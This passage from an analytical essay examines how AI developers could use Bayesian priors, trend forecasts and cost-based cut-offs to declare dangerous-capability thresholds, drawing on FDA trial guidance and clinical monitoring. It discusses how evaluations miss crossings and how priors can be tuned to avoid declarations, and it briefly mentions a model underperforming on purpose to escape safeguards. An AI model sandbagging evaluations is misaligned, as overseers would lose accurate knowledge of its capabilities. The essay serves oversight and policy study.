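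Drug trials use a rule of the same form. The US FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes a success criterion written as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the probability required. It describes several ways to choose c. A company can set c so that a useless drug would pass at most 2.5% of the time, or judge directly whether the remaining chance that the drug doesn't work is small enough. It can also minimise the expected loss from approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one, which is the rule derived above.

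The 2.5% convention would suit capability thresholds badly. If a model exactly at the 40-hour threshold were allowed only a 2.5% chance of triggering a declaration, and the standard error were one doubling, a declaration would require a reading above about 156 hours. Drug trials can ask companies to prove that a drug works because patients keep their existing treatment in the meantime, but with a capability threshold, doing nothing is the dangerous choice. A developer that instead had to show with the same confidence that its model was below the threshold would need a reading under about 10 hours.

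The weak point of the cost-based rule is the cost ratio, which is largely guesswork. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, agreed that a decision needs both a prior and a "threshold of belief" that makes intervention worthwhile. But they deliberately left costs out of their calculations, because any figure would be speculative when nobody could predict what doctors and patients would do after a trial reported its result. Their objection is weaker for false alarms at an AI company, whose framework specifies the safeguards in advance, and stronger for misses, since nobody has a good estimate of the harm from an undetected AI researcher. Leaving the ratio unstated doesn't avoid the problem, because any cut-off implies one. A developer that can't defend a ratio of 4 should at least say which ratios would change its declaration. With the normal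 prior, a miss has to be more than 4.2 times as costly as a false alarm to justify declaring, while three times is enough with the mixture prior.

### Who chooses the prior

The developer usually chooses the prior, because it holds the training records and internal scores that make the best forecast. It also benefits from a sceptical prior, since declaring an AI research threshold reached can oblige it to spend heavily on security or to stop work while its competitors continue. It can get the answer it prefers without cheating. Reducing the forecast's standard deviation from 0.8 doublings to 0.4 lowers the probability in the running example from 19% to 0.2%, and the developer could defend the narrower figure by pointing to how closely recent record-setting models follow the trend.

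*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes how a company under deadline pressure can dismiss the first warning as a false positive and then spend its remaining effort justifying the dismissal, perhaps by adding new tests for that purpose. A trend forecast makes such a dismissal look reasonable, because noisy tests do produce false positives.

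Outsiders have interests too, and a group that wants AI development to slow down would gain from a prior that assigns a high probability to crossing a threshold. Health economists and statisticians have faced this problem for decades. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of methods for assessing medical treatments, warns that subjective priors tend to have predictable biases. It recommends examining a range of priors and stating the evidence behind each one.

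### Fixing the prior before the test

If a developer chooses its prior after seeing the reading, it can adjust the prior until it gets the answer it wants. The FDA asks companies to specify and justify the whole prior in the trial protocol, along with the success criterion. It also asks them to review all the relevant evidence, including evidence that supports scepticism, and to explain why they left out any source. It recommends simulating what would happen if the data conflicted with the prior. An AI developer could likewise commit, before a threshold evaluation, to the years and models behind the trend, the forecast's width, the weight on the wide component and the cut-off.

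The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already write down their evaluation methods beforehand, which guards against fishing for a particular result. It adds that this may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only when they run it. That is a good reason to allow changes to the test but not to the prior, which doesn't depend on how the test goes.

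Timing the forecast is harder, because by the time formal testing starts, staff have watched the model's scores during training and may have used early versions for weeks. A forecast written then could already reflect what they have seen. Companies would do better to file the forecast with an outside body before training begins, and to explain any later change, such as a larger training run than planned.

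The developer should also show how much the prior influences the result. The FDA suggests expressing a prior as an effective sample size, the number of patients whose data would carry the same weight. In the running example, the sample size would count evaluations instead of patients. The forecast's precision is 1/0.64 and one evaluation's precision is 1, so the forecast carries the weight of about 1.6 evaluations, more than the test itself.

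Alongside the raw reading and its standard error, the developer can report the forecast at which its declaration would change. With the 64-hour reading, a forecast width of 0.8 doublings and a 20% cut-off, that forecast is 16.3 hours. The developer's own forecast is 16 hours, so someone with an only slightly higher forecast would declare the threshold reached.

### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

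Clinical researchers often analyse a trial under two opposed priors, a sceptical one that doubts the treatment has a large benefit and an enthusiastic one that expects it to work. This makes disagreement visible. Spiegelhalter, in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas Into Health Care Evaluation*, recommends using a "community of prior distributions" and recognising that many different people have a stake in the result.

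Spiegelhalter and colleagues analysed a trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancers. In 1988, before any results were disclosed, interviewers asked ten clinicians and physicists what they expected. On average, they would recommend the therapy as routine only if it raised one-year survival from 50% to at least 61.5%. They gave a 26% chance that it was that good and a 28% chance that it was worse than conventional radiotherapy. The statisticians turned these opinions into a prior equivalent to data on 48 deaths. They built a second, much more sceptical prior, equivalent to data on 138 deaths, from earlier trials that had favoured conventional treatment.

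A committee reviewed the trial in 1990, when 59 patients had died and neutron therapy appeared to be doing worse. Even under the clinicians' more hopeful prior, the probability that neutron therapy met their standard was 0.4%. The committee backed the investigator's decision to stop recruiting patients. That decision was convincing because it didn't depend on which prior the committee preferred.

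*Monitoring of large randomised clinical trials* describes two cancer trials in the 1990s that used this idea in their monitoring. Before the trials opened, participating clinicians said how much they expected a new radiotherapy schedule to help. The researchers used the answers to make an enthusiastic prior and a sceptical one, then combined each with the accumulating results at the monitoring committee's annual meetings.

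For a capability threshold, the trend forecast can serve as the sceptical prior. An enthusiastic prior, meaning one that expects the model to be capable, might have the same width but be centred on the threshold, so that a crossing is as likely as not. After the 64-hour reading, the probability of being above 40 hours is 19% under the sceptical prior and 66% under the enthusiastic one. With a 20% cut-off, someone using either prior would declare the threshold reached after a reading above 66 hours and not reached after one below 16 hours. Between those figures the declaration depends on the prior, and the running example's reading falls just inside that range.

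The width of that range also indicates how much more testing would help. Replacing one evaluation with four independent ones would narrow the range to 28–41 hours, and an average result of 64 hours would then be decisive. The range would narrow less if the evaluations' errors were correlated.

### Planning tests with a forecast

Someone who won't let a forecast influence the declaration can still use it to decide what to test and when, as developers already do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies typically skip full assessment of models they expect to stay well below the frontier. They look for planned training runs that may produce large jumps, and some monitor scores during training and investigate any marked departure from past patterns, including unexpectedly low scores. Some decide in advance that a certain amount of improvement or time will trigger fuller testing, however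 far the model seems to be from the threshold. They may deliberately test too many models, since missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an extra test. But the Forum says that companies should treat projections of future capability as "indicative only".

A forecast also shows when to start preparing safeguards. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the trend in the running example takes about 85 days to reach 25 hours. Before any test, a new model would then have a 20% chance of being above the threshold, and by about day 173 the chance would be 50%. A company that needs six months to improve its security would have to start immediately, even though its current model is probably below the threshold.

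Safety margins work in a similar way. With the evaluation alone and a 20% cut-off, the developer acts on any reading above 22 hours, which already allows for measurement error. If it also expects better prompting and tools to add half a doubling to the model's ability before the next test, it should act at about 16 hours.

Bova and colleagues modelled what happens when a company has too few tests in the right places. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and give the tests at each point a detection rate. Tests for abilities that the model lacks always fail, and the estimate of danger is the highest level at which any test succeeds. If the detection rate is a constant k, and a model has gone a distance x beyond a threshold, the chance that the tests have not yet shown the crossing is

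e^(−kx)

The estimate also settles, on average, 1/k below the true value. In the main illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by one unit per period. A strong set of tests detects the crossing after half a period on average. A set with a quarter of the detection rate takes 1.5 periods when it succeeds and misses the crossing just under 10% of the time.

They then made the tests sparse above level 6, to simulate evaluators running out of money for harder ones. The chance of missing the crossing rose to about 10% for the strong set and 40% for the weak one. When they moved the threshold into the sparse region, both sets missed it more than 80% of the time. METR's suite has a similar problem at the running example's 40-hour threshold, because it contains only a handful of long tasks.

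A company could use its forecast to decide which tests to build next, but the same researchers warn against relying on it too heavily. If a company builds tests only just above its current estimate of danger, and that estimate is too low, each new set of tests will also be set too low and the errors will accumulate. Relying on past trends also delays the discovery that the trend has changed. The researchers recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the estimated frontier and much harder ones. Their numbers are illustrative, and they acknowledge that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. Because they also assume that tests never give false positives, their model describes the consequences of testing too little but can't show when a company declares too often.

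### A forecast that can only raise an alarm

Under a one-way rule, the forecast can make a declaration more likely but never less likely. The developer calculates the probability of a crossing twice, once from the evaluation alone with a flat prior and once with the forecast included, and acts on the higher figure. Barnett and Thiergart don't propose this rule, but their position lends it some support. They want regulators to be able to halt development if evaluations show a high enough probability that a system is dangerous, or that future systems will be dangerous before adequate security is in place. They would also require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind any safety claim and submit them to outside experts. They think there is no track record of accurate forecasting, so a developer would struggle to justify using a forecast to dismiss a worrying test result.

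The rule helps most when the trend has already passed the threshold. If the forecast is 64 hours and the model scores 16, the evaluation alone gives a 9% chance that the model is above 40 hours. Including the forecast raises that to 43%, so the developer declares the threshold reached unless further testing explains the low score. This makes it harder for a model to avoid safeguards by underperforming on purpose, but it also means that a single evaluation can clear the model only if the score is below about 7.5 hours.

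When the forecast is reassuring, the developer has to ignore it, which produces many false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, each with a forecast of 16 hours and one evaluation, and uses the 20% cut-off. If the forecasts are right, about five of the models are above the threshold. If progress has sped up and the forecasts are two doublings too low, about 80 are. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic would imply an error of that size at six months if it applied to time horizons. The table shows the number of mistakes in each case and their weighted total, with each false alarm counted as 1 and each miss as 4.

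| Rule | Forecast right: false alarms | Forecast right: misses | Cost | Forecast two doublings too low: false alarms | Forecast two doublings too low: misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior | 3.8 | 3.2 | 17 | 2.7 | 34.1 | 139 |
| Mixture prior | 6.0 | 2.7 | 17 | 3.9 | 27.3 | 113 |
| One-way rule | 31.1 | 0.6 | 34 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 32 |

If the forecast is right, the one-way rule costs twice as much as using the forecast in full. It also costs more than never declaring, which would cost about 20. Only about four of every 35 models the developer declares above the threshold are actually above it. A developer that raised so many false alarms might well start to ignore them or lobby for higher thresholds, and the table includes neither effect.

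If the forecast is wrong, the one-way rule limits the damage, while the other two rules miss a third or more of the models that crossed the threshold. The one-way rule adds about 17 to the developer's loss if the forecast is right and cuts it by about 107 if the forecast is two doublings too low. It is therefore the better choice if the chance of an error that large is above about 14%. The record of past forecasts doesn't rule out a chance that high, and for AI research there is hardly any record. The case for the rule is weaker if the likely errors are smaller.

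The one-way rule also gives the developer a reason to improve its tests. Using four independent evaluations cuts the chance of a false alarm for a 16-hour model from 32% to 4%, while doubling the evaluation's noise raises it from 32% to 57%. But a developer that uses a reassuring forecast in full can gain from noisy tests. The developer controls the quality of its tests, so it makes sense for it to bear the consequences of their noise. A regulator could therefore require the one-way rule while evaluations are poor, and let the forecast count in both directions once a developer has several independent tests that reach well beyond the threshold.

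### Precautionary declarations

Developers have already applied the safeguards for a capability threshold without showing that a model had reached it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the safeguards its policy then required for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The company said it had not determined whether the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

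OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra followed the same pattern for cyberattacks. Because the company had acted on suspicion, some of the protection was already in place when it confirmed in September that Astra had crossed the threshold. Waiting for proof would have delayed that protection by several weeks.

These decisions fit the cost-based rule, in which the developer acts once a crossing is likely enough, even if it is not the most likely explanation. None of the three announcements included a probability or a cut-off, so outsiders can't tell whether "cannot rule out" meant 5% or 45%. With the normal prior and a 20% cut-off, about seven in ten of the models that a developer declares above the threshold would be below it, even if the forecast is right and the developer is following the best policy for those costs. Developers should therefore make clear that a precautionary declaration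 reports a risk, not a demonstrated ability.

Once the safeguards are in place, a developer also has less reason to find out whether the model crossed the threshold. Its next forecast is then worse, because nobody knows whether the last one was right. A developer that makes a precautionary declaration could commit to finishing the tests and publishing the results by a set date.

Precaution is harder to apply to AI research thresholds, because some obligations are far more burdensome than others. A company may well accept the security standard that comes with OpenAI's High level for a model with a 20% chance of qualifying, but the Critical level requires a halt. If a mistaken halt is half as bad as a miss, the cut-off rises to 33%, and neither the normal nor the mixture prior in the running example would lead to a declaration. Companies may also declare that a threshold has not been reached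 while in real doubt, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, with less confidence than in any of its earlier determinations. A framework with intermediate steps would make such cases easier. At 20%, for example, a developer could tighten security and bring in outside evaluators, then halt only if the probability stayed above a higher cut-off after their tests.
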